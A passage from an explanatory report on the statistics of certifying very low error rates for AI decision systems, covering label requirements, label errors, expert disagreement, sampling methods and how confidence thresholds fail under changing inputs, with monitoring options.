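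Adding labels after a failed test makes it easier for a bad system to pass, just as retrying on the same labels does. Suppose a system fails a test that allows no errors because the first 2,995 cases contain one. The operator then labels more cases, for a total of about 4,740, and applies a test that allows one error. Each test alone has a 5% chance of passing a system with a true error rate of 0.1%, but using both in this way raises the overall chance to about 7.6%.

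### Coverage, related cases and groups

Labelling a random sample of all cases uses many labels on cases that the system won't accept. At 20% coverage, it takes about 15,000 labelled cases to get 2,995 accepted ones. The operator can avoid this by setting the threshold with other data and then labelling only cases above it. To test several thresholds in order, as in Learn then Test, the operator needs labels only for cases above the lowest one.

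Sometimes there are barely enough cases in the world, or too few, to meet this requirement. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying their disease search tool at 80% accuracy, with 10% coverage, would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, while their study had 939. The required number is so high, even for this loose target, partly because the tool's measured accuracy on those cases was close to 80%, which leaves almost no margin.

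Their patients also aren't independent. Several may have the same disease, and a tool that misses it in one is likely to miss it in the others. Jiang and colleagues put the resulting reduction in effective sample size at a factor of about 2.9. At that rate, 2,995 accepted cases would be equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, and an error-free sample would support a claim that the error rate is below 0.29%, instead of below 0.1%. Customer messages can cluster in the same way, for example when a billing fault leads hundreds of people to write nearly the same complaint.

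Setting a separate threshold for each department multiplies the number of labelled cases required. A company with 50 departments that wants a 0.1% error rate in each needs at least 50 × 2,995 = 149,750 accepted cases. If it also wants at most a 5% chance that any of the 50 thresholds is bad, the Bonferroni correction limits each test's failure probability to 5% / 50 = 0.1%. Each department then needs 6,905 error-free cases, for a total of 345,250.

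The company could merge small departments for testing. Priye and colleagues studied how to choose mergers so that as much traffic as possible has a certified threshold. The resulting groups may make no sense to the people who use them. On one set of voice assistant requests, allowing mergers only within the same broad topic reduced the share of traffic with a certified threshold by 17 to 25 percentage points.

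Each new version of the model needs a new test. With monthly updates, testing a 0.1% target takes at least 35,940 accepted cases a year if each test uses fresh labels. For routing, the company can reuse old labels, because the right department for a message doesn't depend on the model. But each reuse counts as another attempt on the same labels, and the sample stops being a fair test if developers have used it to improve the new version. If the model writes free-form answers, people have to grade the new answers for each version.

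Checking a threshold on a second sample is useful even when the model's version hasn't changed. Brom and Li collected Jev's answers to two further sets of about 3,000 requests, and thresholds chosen with statistical bounds met their targets in four of six cases. The two failures included thresholds chosen by Learn then Test.

### Wrong labels set a floor

All these calculations assume that the labels are right. Suppose 0.5% of them are wrong. A perfect model disagrees with every wrong label, so its measured error rate is 0.5%. In a sample of 2,995 cases, it would have about 15 apparent errors, and its chance of having none would be about one in three million. A larger sample doesn't help, because it measures the same 0.5% more precisely. Even if only 0.05% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would pass the three tests above 22%, 57% and 82% of the time.

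Wrong labels can also hide errors when the model and the labeller make the same mistake. *CascadeFilter* (2026) shows that true accuracy can be lower than measured accuracy by at most the share of labels that are wrong. A system certified at a 0.1% error rate against labels of which 0.5% are wrong may therefore have a true error rate of up to 0.6%.

Errors in well-known test sets are often this common or much more common. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed samples from fifteen such sets. They gave each question to several language models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as one that gave the number of stalls first as ten and then as twenty.

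| Test set | Questions reviewed | Removed or corrected | Average errors per model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SVAMP, simpler school mathematics | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| Winograd, what a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

On most of the sets, faulty questions and labels caused more than half of the apparent model errors. The rest were real errors, some of them on very easy questions. For example, several leading models of the time misread a sentence about stirring coffee with a pen and said the pen had got full of ink.

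The cleaned sets are too small to test for very low error rates. The largest has 274 questions, so by the rule of three a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. The review also missed any wrong label that all the models agreed with.

Correcting labels can change how trustworthy a confidence score appears. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. A program compared the answers with a list of accepted ones, and the researchers then checked every apparent error. The program had rejected "Hazell" because the accepted answer was "James Hazell", and the list credited Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam tennis titles when the model's answer of eight was right. Correcting such errors raised accuracy by four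 percentage points for DeepSeek and three for Claude. It also made both models look much better calibrated, because a confident, correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

Wrong labels distort the measured error rate most among the highest-confidence answers. If 10,000 accepted answers contain 10 real errors and 50 wrong labels, about five in six apparent errors are label errors. An operator who responds by raising the confidence threshold will accept fewer answers without making the system any safer.

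Meyer and colleagues only inspected answers marked wrong, so their corrections could only raise accuracy. A fair audit also has to recheck answers marked right. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the answers marked right are wrong, the operator would have to recheck 2,995 of them and find no mistakes, which amounts to labelling the whole sample twice.

Software can do only part of this work. Meyer and colleagues had Claude check claims from short biographies against Wikipedia, then overturned 15 of the 20 contradictions it reported. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image test sets, automated judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited 400,000 labels on scanned documents and found that many errors came from undefined category boundaries. A model trained on such labels learns the same mistakes and gives them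 high confidence, so the usual method of looking for labels to which a model gives low probability misses them.

### When experts disagree

Some decisions have no agreed right answer to use as a label. Suppose two careful physicians disagree about 2% of prescription renewals. An AI that always made the same decision as the first would agree with the second only 98% of the time. It would fail Legion's second test in Utah, which requires more than 99% agreement, even if both physicians' decisions were medically acceptable.

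The usual way to reduce labelling errors is to have more people label each case. If three labellers each get 1% of yes/no questions wrong, independently, their majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The third labeller is needed only when the first two disagree, so the average is about two labels per case. A label error rate of 0.03% is low enough to check a 0.1% target but too high to check a 0.01% target. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an unclear medical record can mislead all three labellers, just as an unclear message can mislead two models.

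*TamilEOT* (2026) studied whether callers in recorded Tamil phone conversations had finished speaking. Labels were right 99.3% of the time when two labellers agreed, compared with 93.5% when they disagreed. The 0.7% error rate for agreed labels was still seven times as high as a 0.1% target. The check covered only 197 clips, so that 0.7% represents at most one wrong label. Three of the human verdicts used as the reference also turned out to be wrong.

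Adding labellers doesn't help when the disagreement is about policy. If some physicians renew a sleeping pill prescription after a phone call and others insist on a visit, a majority vote records which practice is more common. The operator then has to decide what counts as an error. They could count only decisions that every expert rejects, which suits a system meant to avoid clear harm, or they could write a rule and label cases by it.

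A third option is to drop disputed cases from the test, as Meyer and colleagues did with a question about the origin of French fries. This is safe only if the system sends such cases to a person. Otherwise the system will decide disputed cases that the certificate doesn't cover. If 0.05% of accepted decisions are clearly wrong and another 2% are disputed, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 2.05%, and the operator should report both figures.

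### Labelling likely errors more often

Several methods are meant to get more information from each label. The simplest is to label suspicious cases more often and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose a system accepts 100,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a second model disagrees with 10,000 of them, including 90 of the wrong ones. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about five errors. If the operator instead labels 2,500 of the disputed answers and 2,500 of the others, the sample should contain about 23 errors.

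To estimate the total number of errors, the operator counts each error found among the disputed answers as 4, because one in four of them has a label, and each error found among the undisputed answers as 36. This estimate is about as precise as one based on 14,000 random labels. But three times out of four, the sample will contain no errors from the undisputed answers, and the estimate will then leave out the confident mistakes that both models make.

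Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested a more elaborate version at very low error rates. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each, and had three fairly small models answer by majority vote over several attempts. The errors were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors came from versions with the fraction 2/7. Their program learned which values caused errors, sampled those values more often and weighted the results to compensate.

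For one model and problem, this method gave the same precision as random sampling with 156 times fewer model runs. Often it needed only two to five times fewer, and in some cases almost as many. It accurately measured error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, and distinguished two models with rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same problem. A program could calculate every right answer, so the researchers could use up to a million runs per estimate without human labels, and the method saved only computing time. It also depends on errors being concentrated in inputs that the program can identify, which is much easier with a template than with real messages. For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this kind of sampling often finds no failures and returns an estimate of zero.

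Using a model's uncertainty to choose which cases to label can make confidence intervals unreliable. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, estimated the share of fraudulent payments among 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, three methods that favored cases with uncertain model predictions gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true rate only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform random sampling.

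The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these methods rarely sampled them. When a sample included none of them, the estimate was too low and the interval too narrow. Wu and colleagues suspect that this and the small number of frauds in each sample caused the failures. An operator looking for errors among highly confident answers faces the same difficulty, since the errors that matter most are in answers the model rated as very likely to be correct.

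### Combining human labels with a model's labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a model to label every case and a smaller human-labelled sample to correct for the model's mistakes. Suppose a second model checks 100,000 accepted answers and marks 0.16% as wrong. People label a random 5,000 of them and find five errors, while the second model marked nine of the same 5,000. Its count in the sample was too high by 4/5,000, or 0.08 percentage points, and subtracting this from 0.16% gives a corrected estimate of 0.08%.

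The general formula, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), adds a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (checker's error rate on the unlabelled cases) + average over the labelled cases of (human verdict − λ × checker's verdict)

Each verdict is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the checker is biased, because the bias can be measured on the labelled cases. This assumes that the two groups of cases come from the same source and that the human labels are right. When λ is 0, the checker has no effect on the estimate.

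The saving depends on how well the checker's verdicts match the human ones. For rare errors and a very large number of unlabelled cases, the best choice of λ reduces the human labels needed by a fraction of about

(share of errors the checker catches) × (share of its alarms that are correct).

A checker that catches 80% of errors and is right in half of its alarms saves 40% of the labels. If it catches 80% of errors but raises a false alarm on 1% of correct answers, then at an error rate of 0.1% only about 7% of its alarms are right, and it saves 6% of the labels. A checker that seems quite accurate can therefore save very few labels when errors are very rare.

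*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that an uninformative model does not reduce the number of human labels needed. A poor model can increase that number. In the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a test that needed 35 human labels by the ordinary method needed 40 with a weak model. In another test, with only 1,000 unlabelled cases, the number rose from 652 to 869.

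In the fraud data, the closest test at 0.1%, prediction-powered inference intervals contained the true rate 92% of the time, short of the intended 95%. Uniform sampling did equally well, and the methods that let the model choose did much worse. The intervals assume that the estimate roughly follows a bell curve, but a sample with five or six frauds is too small for that to hold. The exact binomial test doesn't make this assumption, so it remains the safer basis for a certificate when errors are this rare.

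### Extrapolating the tail

The most ambitious way to use fewer labels is to measure fairly common events and predict much rarer ones from a fitted curve. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful outputs, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. For each request, they measured the probability that the model would produce the harmful output. This probability can be well above zero even if the model normally refuses. They converted the probabilities to a scale on which the highest values should fall along a straight line, fitted the line to the ten highest, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

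Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse tests. That accuracy is useful for a developer judging whether a danger is likely to appear after release, but too imprecise for certifying an error rate. With that margin, a forecast of 0.1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the highest values continue along the line, which they don't for many common distributions, including the bell curve. The second is that the small sample includes the kinds of request that produce the highest values in the large one. If a kind of request is too rare to appear among 900 requests but common enough to appear among 90,000, the forecast may be far too low.

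Jones and colleagues tested the method on events much rarer than 0.1%, but not on wrong answers that a system accepts with high confidence. An operator could similarly plot the error rate at several moderate thresholds and extend the curve to a strict one, but this can underestimate the error rate, as Model C from the previous section shows. As its coverage falls from 100% to 95.5%, its error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. A straight line through those points reaches zero at about 95% coverage, but the actual error rate stays at 0.5% however strict the threshold becomes.

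## Do thresholds hold when the inputs change?

The label counts so far are valid only if future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. A company that certifies a threshold in March will still be using it in June, when it may have a new product or customers in another country. Small changes like these can double the error rate when the target is 0.1%, though they hardly matter when it is 10%.

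### How small a change is enough

Suppose a company's certified threshold has a true error rate of 0.1%, and then a new kind of message starts to arrive. The new messages make up 0.5% of accepted messages, and the model gets 20% of the new ones wrong. This adds 0.5% × 20% = 0.1 percentage points, so the error rate doubles to about 0.2%. The same change would raise a 5% error rate to about 5.1%, which would be hard to notice. The new messages are also easy to overlook, because if the system accepts a fifth of its traffic, they may be only one in 1,000 incoming messages.

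The error rate can rise by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new accepted cases. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probability in one group and its probability in the other, and a wrong answer is one such event. In the example, the distance is at most 0.5%, and the error rate would reach 0.6% if the model got every new message wrong. The distance depends on the correct answers as well as the text of the messages. If the company moves refunds from billing to a new team, customers write the same messages as before, but "billing" is now the wrong answer to some of them.

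Brom and Li call the gap between the target error rate and the actual error rate the *slack*. A system with a 5% target and an actual rate of 3.8% has 1.2 percentage points of slack. With a 0.1% target, even a system that makes no errors has only 0.1 percentage points of slack.

### Fresh requests from the same collection

In Brom and Li's test on fresh voice-assistant requests, certified thresholds failed in two of six cases, even though the requests came from the same public collection as the original ones. The fine-tuned multilingual version of Laya was right on 97.5% of the original requests and 96.5% of the fresh ones. On the fresh requests, its thresholds chosen by Learn then Test missed a 1% target in 30% of trials, when only 5% was permitted. The English version's accuracy rose slightly, from 88.6% on the original requests to 89.3% on the fresh ones, but its scores ranked the fresh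 requests differently. Its thresholds for a 5% target failed in 6.1% of trials, which was much closer to the permitted 5%.

A model can return different scores for the same input. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) took 500 questions from each of five datasets and sent each question to Jev four times. Depending on the dataset, Jev chose the same option every time for 96.4% to 99.8% of the questions, but it returned identical probabilities for only 19% to 87%. Some probabilities differed by as much as 0.29 between runs. A case near the threshold can therefore be accepted automatically on one call and sent to a person on the next.

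### Another language

Brom and Li also set a threshold for Jev on English requests, with a 5% target, and applied it to different requests from the same collection in 51 other languages and regional variants. The threshold reliably met the target in only eight of them. In the other 43, it missed the target in 31% to 100% of trials. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, did not reveal these failures, as it was at most 0.030 in every language.

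The threshold accepted more than 99% of the English requests, with a slack of 1.2 points. It failed in every language where Jev's accuracy was below its English accuracy by at least that much, and held in all the others, where the loss was at most 1.1 points.

Developers often pick a round number such as 0.9 instead of certifying a threshold. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that threshold on 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, using decision services from three companies. For the request "hey siri what's the time", GPT-6 Luna picked the right option and gave it a probability of 0.98. It also picked the right option in Swahili and Javanese, but gave it probabilities of 0.52 and 0.30. Both are below 0.9, so a person would have had to handle those requests.

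| Service | Coverage, English | Lowest coverage | Selective risk, English | Highest selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 59% | 27% (Javanese) | 5.1% | 8.1% (Javanese) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 33% (Tamil) | 3.6% | 7.0% (Albanian) |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% (Welsh) | 3.6% | 8.2% (Albanian) |

Here, changing the language mostly reduced coverage, because the models were less confident when they were less accurate. Losing coverage is safer than making more errors, but one service's selective risk still more than doubled in the worst case. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-6 Luna's selective risk reached 29% in Urdu.

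Setting a separate threshold for each language controls the error rate but still leaves coverage lower in other languages than in English. When Yao and colleagues fitted each threshold to a 5% error rate, coverage was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Translating the requests into English first nearly closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold, but requests originally in English still had higher coverage when every language was held to a 5% error rate.

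*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) shows why recalibration may not help. It tested open-weight models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC of token-probability confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate in an African language no higher than its overall English error rate, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. Platt scaling lowered the ECE in the African languages but left that 7.6% unchanged, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

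Language itself may not cause the gap between the African-language and English results. Confidence also ranked English answers poorly when the questions were hard, and the gap almost disappeared when Grimbly compared the African-language results with those on English questions hard enough to give the same accuracy. Either way, the operator cannot use confidence to separate enough right answers from the wrong ones.

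### Typing errors

To test the effect of ordinary typing errors, Brom and Li changed letters in 5% to 20% of the words and, in some tests, also removed accents and punctuation. This lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, depending on the kind and amount of noise. Thresholds set on clean text for a 5% target became unreliable in 9 of 12 noisy conditions, missing the target in 13% to 81% of trials. On news headlines, typing errors lowered Jev's accuracy by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, but thresholds still missed the same target in 20% of trials. An operator who monitors overall accuracy could therefore miss these threshold failures.

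They also searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests to the fine-tuned Laya. A single typo changed the decision in 27.5% of the requests. The overturned decisions had a median probability of 0.9999 before the typo. In English, "open temperature" was classified as a weather query with a probability of 0.9993, but "open temprature" was classified as a request to play music.

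A threshold of 0.99 would still have stopped some of these errors by sending the decisions to a person. In the three examples that the paper prints, the new answers had probabilities of 0.33 (for "open temprature"), 0.92 and 0.90. The search shows that a score of 0.9999 does not mean a decision is robust, but not how often a typo produces a new wrong answer that also scores 0.9999. Real typos are usually less damaging than the worst one a program can find.

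A model may rely on details that nobody thought to keep constant. Brom and Li fine-tuned Laya to tell fake Portuguese news from real news with about 98% accuracy. Removing the punctuation cut its accuracy by 34 points. In the training data, fake stories had more exclamation marks and quotation marks, and a simple classifier given no words was right 81% of the time. A new program that strips punctuation before sending the text could therefore immediately make a threshold unreliable.

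Adding noise to the training data raised the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy on noisy Portuguese voice-assistant requests from 93.0% to 94.6%, without reducing its accuracy of about 96% on clean text. The operator still has to set the threshold using labelled cases with the same rate of typing errors as the real traffic.

### Changed class frequencies

Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage. Suppose the bank's system accepts the same share of complaints as of other messages, and gets 0.7% of the accepted complaints and one in 3,000 of the other accepted messages wrong. Before the outage, its overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.7% + 0.9 × 0.033% = 0.1%. After the outage, it is 0.3%, although the model is still just as accurate on each kind of message.

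Moderate changes in category frequency did less damage in their experiments. They chose a threshold for Jev that accepted 80% of labelled cases, then resampled the test data to create 200 mixes of the categories. On average, selective risk rose from 3.1% to 3.9% for types of question and from 20.5% to 20.9% for financial sentiment. An error rate of 0.1% would rise to about 0.13% if it grew by the same proportion as the first increase, or to 0.9% if it grew by the same number of percentage points. The data don't show which estimate is closer, and some of the 200 mixes may have had much larger increases than the average.

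When only the frequencies of the options change, a program can partly correct the scores without new labels. It multiplies each option's probability by the ratio of its estimated new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It averages these probabilities across cases to get a better estimate of the new frequencies, and repeats the process until the estimate settles. This reduced Jev's ECE on hate-speech data from 0.271 to 0.254, while a correction fitted on labelled cases reduced it to 0.071. The method assumes that complaints after the outage read like complaints before it.

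### Missing information and changed options

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect missing information by replacing the right option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models tested, GPT-5 and older ones, chose this option in only 15.6% to 38.2% of cases. The share of questions answered wrongly with a stated confidence of at least about 0.8 rose from 3.4% to 18.6% for GPT-5 and from 18% to 43% for GPT-4o.

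The experiment removes an answer rather than a fact about the patient, so it is only indirect evidence about incomplete medical records. In another test, the researchers left the questions intact and added a warning that some information might be missing. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, which was reasonable because the questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

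A company can also change the list of options. If it closes a department, messages that used to go there should go to "Other". *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small open-weight decision models. One model, Intern-Decision, was tested on 329 questions that it had classified correctly in a separate test. It chose the right option for 97.9% of them when their category had its own option, but for only 23.1% when the category belonged under "Other".

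That result is for a definition of "Other" that excluded the categories with their own options. Listing the categories that belonged under "Other" worked much better. On the full set of 500 questions, Intern-Decision chose "Other" correctly 59% of the time with the list and 23% with the definition by exclusion. For another model, Kev, the figures were 88% with the list and 74% by exclusion. The study did not apply confidence thresholds, which might have sent some of these errors to a person. But the differences are enough to show that an operator shouldn't reuse an old threshold after changing the options, or even their descriptions.

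### Transfer between question sets

Researchers knew before today's language models that confidence can become unreliable on new data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues studied how distribution shift affects uncertainty estimates, and Brom and Li cite their work as evidence that single-temperature corrections fail. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues trained a separate model to predict errors in question answering. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), examples from a known new domain improved that model.

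Terven and colleagues calibrated a confidence filter for Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, then used it unchanged on questions people had typed into Google. The error rate among the answers it accepted was 23.0% for trivia and 63.6% for the Google questions. They also trained a separate selector to judge the answers. With the selector, the error rate was lower on both sets, but it still rose from 14.5% for trivia to 43.0% for the Google questions.

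The true error rates were lower than measured because the grading program required an exact match with a reference answer. In a check of 150 responses chosen to cover different cases, ChatGPT proposed a label for each and one person reviewed them all. The check found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. These grading errors occurred about equally often in the two question sets, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

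### Reweighting the labelled cases

An operator who knows how the traffic has changed can reuse old labels by giving more weight to the cases that are now more common. Suppose Spanish messages were 1% of the accepted cases in the labelled sample and are now 10% of accepted traffic. Each labelled Spanish message then counts as 10 cases, and every other message counts as 0.91.

The more uneven the weights, the less the sample is worth. A rough measure is the effective sample size:

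effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 10% of incoming messages are in Spanish, the labelled cases have to be weighted to match that share, which reduces the effective sample size. With 10,000 labelled cases, of which 100 are in Spanish, the effective size is 5,500. If only 10 are in Spanish, each has to count as 100 cases, and the effective size drops to about 925. That is too small to certify a 0.1% error rate, even with no errors, so the operator should label more Spanish messages before certifying the threshold.

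Reweighting assumes *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input does not. It can't correct for a new refund policy, which changes the right answers, or for a kind of message missing from the labelled sample, since there are no examples to reweight.

The weights are usually uncertain. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that either certifies both an error rate and a minimum coverage or issues no certificate. In tests on 1,024 artificial settings, it issued a certificate in 583 with exact weights but in only eight with weights estimated from data. None of these certificates was wrong. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact clearly exceeded the permitted failure rate in 662 settings.

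Liu and colleagues tried their method on a real change in inputs, from one set of reading questions to another based on news stories, and it did not issue a certificate. An operator would then have to label new cases, which is expensive but much better than relying on a certificate that no longer applies.

Another approach gives more weight to past cases whose text resembles the current one. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove a bound for this method at a fixed threshold level. The bound is the target plus twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between the risk of each past case and that of the current one. At a target of 0.1%, an average distance of 0.05% raises the bound to 0.2%. The operator can't calculate this distance from the text alone, so they can use the bound to understand what could go wrong but not to certify a threshold. In the paper's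 experiments, similarity weights had no consistent advantage over using recent cases.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Online methods make no assumption about how the inputs change. The system keeps a permitted error level and updates it after every decision:

new level = old level + γ × (target − error)

Here the error is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower level means a stricter threshold. Opoku and Banahene prove that the average error rate approaches the target for any sequence of inputs and any weighting of past cases.

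At very low targets, this rule can shut the system down after a single error. With a target of 0.1% and a step size of 0.005, one error lowers the level from 0.001 to about −0.004, and the system accepts nothing while the level is negative. Each case without an error raises the level by only 0.000005, so people have to handle about 800 cases before the system accepts anything again. A smaller step avoids these shutdowns but makes the system slower to respond to a real problem.

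The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day for 100 days could make all of its 1,000 permitted errors on a single day, getting 10% of that day's decisions wrong. The rule requires feedback after every decision on whether it was right. That is realistic for predicting tomorrow's demand, but a company that sorts messages may learn about an error only when a customer complains.

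### How long it takes to notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%

Suppose a system accepts 10,000 cases a day and people audit 100 of them at random. At an error rate of 0.1%, they find an error every 10 days on average. If the rate rises to 0.3%, they find one every three or four days, while the system makes 20 more errors a day than before. The table assumes the rise happens at the start of the monitoring period.

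| Method | What triggers a response | How soon it notices the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | A visible change in the mix of inputs | Within days if the new mix caused the rise, otherwise never |
| Online adjustment | Each audited error | After three or four days on average, but it reacts the same way to a single error in a healthy system |
| Monthly count | At least 7 errors in 3,000 audited cases | 79% chance by the end of the month |
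| Anytime-valid test | A running score of 20 or more | After about 26 days on average |
| Monthly requalification | Any error in 3,000 audited cases | Almost certainly by the end of the month, but it also rejects a system with a 0.05% error rate 78% of the time |

The monthly count has about a 3% chance of raising a false alarm if the error rate is still 0.1%. That figure applies to a single test at the end of the month. If the auditors checked every day and raised the alarm as soon as the results seemed bad, a false alarm would be more likely.

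An *anytime-valid* test lets auditors check the results after every audited case. One simple version starts with a score of 1. Each error multiplies the score by 3, because errors are three times as likely at an error rate of 0.3% as at 0.1%. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. If the error rate never exceeds 0.1%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the test runs. At 0.3%, the score takes about 2,600 audited cases on average to reach 20. If 1% of accepted cases are audited, the system has by then accepted 260,000 cases and made about 780 errors, compared with 260 at a 0.1% error rate.

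A long good record makes this test slower to detect a rise in the error rate. After a year at 0.1%, the score is so low that it would typically take more than nine months to reach 20 once the rate rose. The operator can restart the test every month, but each restart brings another false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

The delay depends on the number of audited cases, so small services have to wait much longer. In the earlier example, physicians review 5% of a prescription service's 1,000 monthly renewals, so collecting 2,600 reviews takes more than four years. The service would need to review every renewal to detect the rise in under three months.

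### Requalifying the threshold in each time window

The operator can certify the threshold again in each time window instead of only raising an alarm. Brom and Li tested this on streams of 9,000 voice-assistant requests, with a 5% target and windows of 500 requests. Partway through each stream, they either added requests on new topics or swapped the labels within two pairs of categories. The system got labels for a random 5% of accepted requests and for every request it passed to a person.

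With an unchanged threshold, the selective risk was above 5% in 94% of the windows after the new topics appeared and in 96% after the labels changed. Requalifying the threshold by running Learn then Test again in each window reduced these shares to 37% and 21%. With an online method that adjusted the threshold from feedback, the shares were 94% and 95%, almost the same as with the unchanged threshold. Requalification had the lowest total cost in both tests when an error cost as much as ten reviews, but it needed 302 and 572 labels per 1,000 requests, respectively.

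Retraining the model was slower. The system decided when to retrain using only about 25 audited requests per window. It typically started retraining 1,924 requests after the new topics appeared and 2,792 requests after the labels changed. The delays were this long even with a 5% target, where errors are fifty times as common as at 0.1%.

At a 0.1% target, with 100 audited cases a day, a one-week window provides only 700 cases, too few to certify any threshold. A month provides just enough, but only if there are no errors. A longer window would give a good system a better chance of passing, but it would also include older cases and so rely on the inputs having been stable for longer.

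The audit has to include a random sample of the cases the system accepted without review. Labels from cases that people have already reviewed can't replace this sample. The system passed those cases on because its confidence was low, so they don't show how often its confident answers are wrong.

### What would show that the inputs are stable enough

The most direct evidence comes from a test in time order. The operator sets the threshold on labelled cases from one period, then counts the errors among accepted cases in later periods without changing anything. Each month needs enough labelled cases to estimate its own error rate. An operator who only looks at the whole year's cases together can miss a month with an error rate of 1.2%, because the average is still 0.1% if the other eleven months have no errors.

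The operator can also measure how much of the accepted traffic is new. By the total variation argument, if a new kind of case makes up no more than 0.1% of accepted cases, it can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, even if the model gets all of them wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the share is this small, a reviewer would have to read 2,995 accepted cases without finding a new kind. Checking the error rate itself takes as many cases, but here the reviewer doesn't need to work out the right answers, and software can look for unusual languages, missing fields and unfamiliar words. This check won't detect a change in the right answers to familiar messages.

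The company can stress-test the threshold using messages it has already labelled. It can add typing errors, translate the messages or remove their punctuation, then count the wrong answers above the threshold. If errors among 10,000 accepted messages rise from 5 (0.05%) to 40 (0.4%) after the changes, the threshold meets a 0.1% target only while messages like the altered ones are rare. Removing facts from a message may change the right answer, so someone has to label those cases again.

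Changes to the model are easier to catch than changes in the inputs. A company can send the same 10,000 labelled cases to its provider every night, at a cost of about 16 cents a night at the price Brom and Li report for Jev. If the system accepted all of these cases, a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.3% would increase the number of errors from about 10 to about 30, which the company would see the next morning.

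A company can retest a threshold before it changes a form with fixed fields that its own software fills in. But customers who write in their own words can start using a new phrase, language or translation app without warning. For their messages, a year in which audits found no change is weak evidence about next month unless the audits were large enough to detect one.
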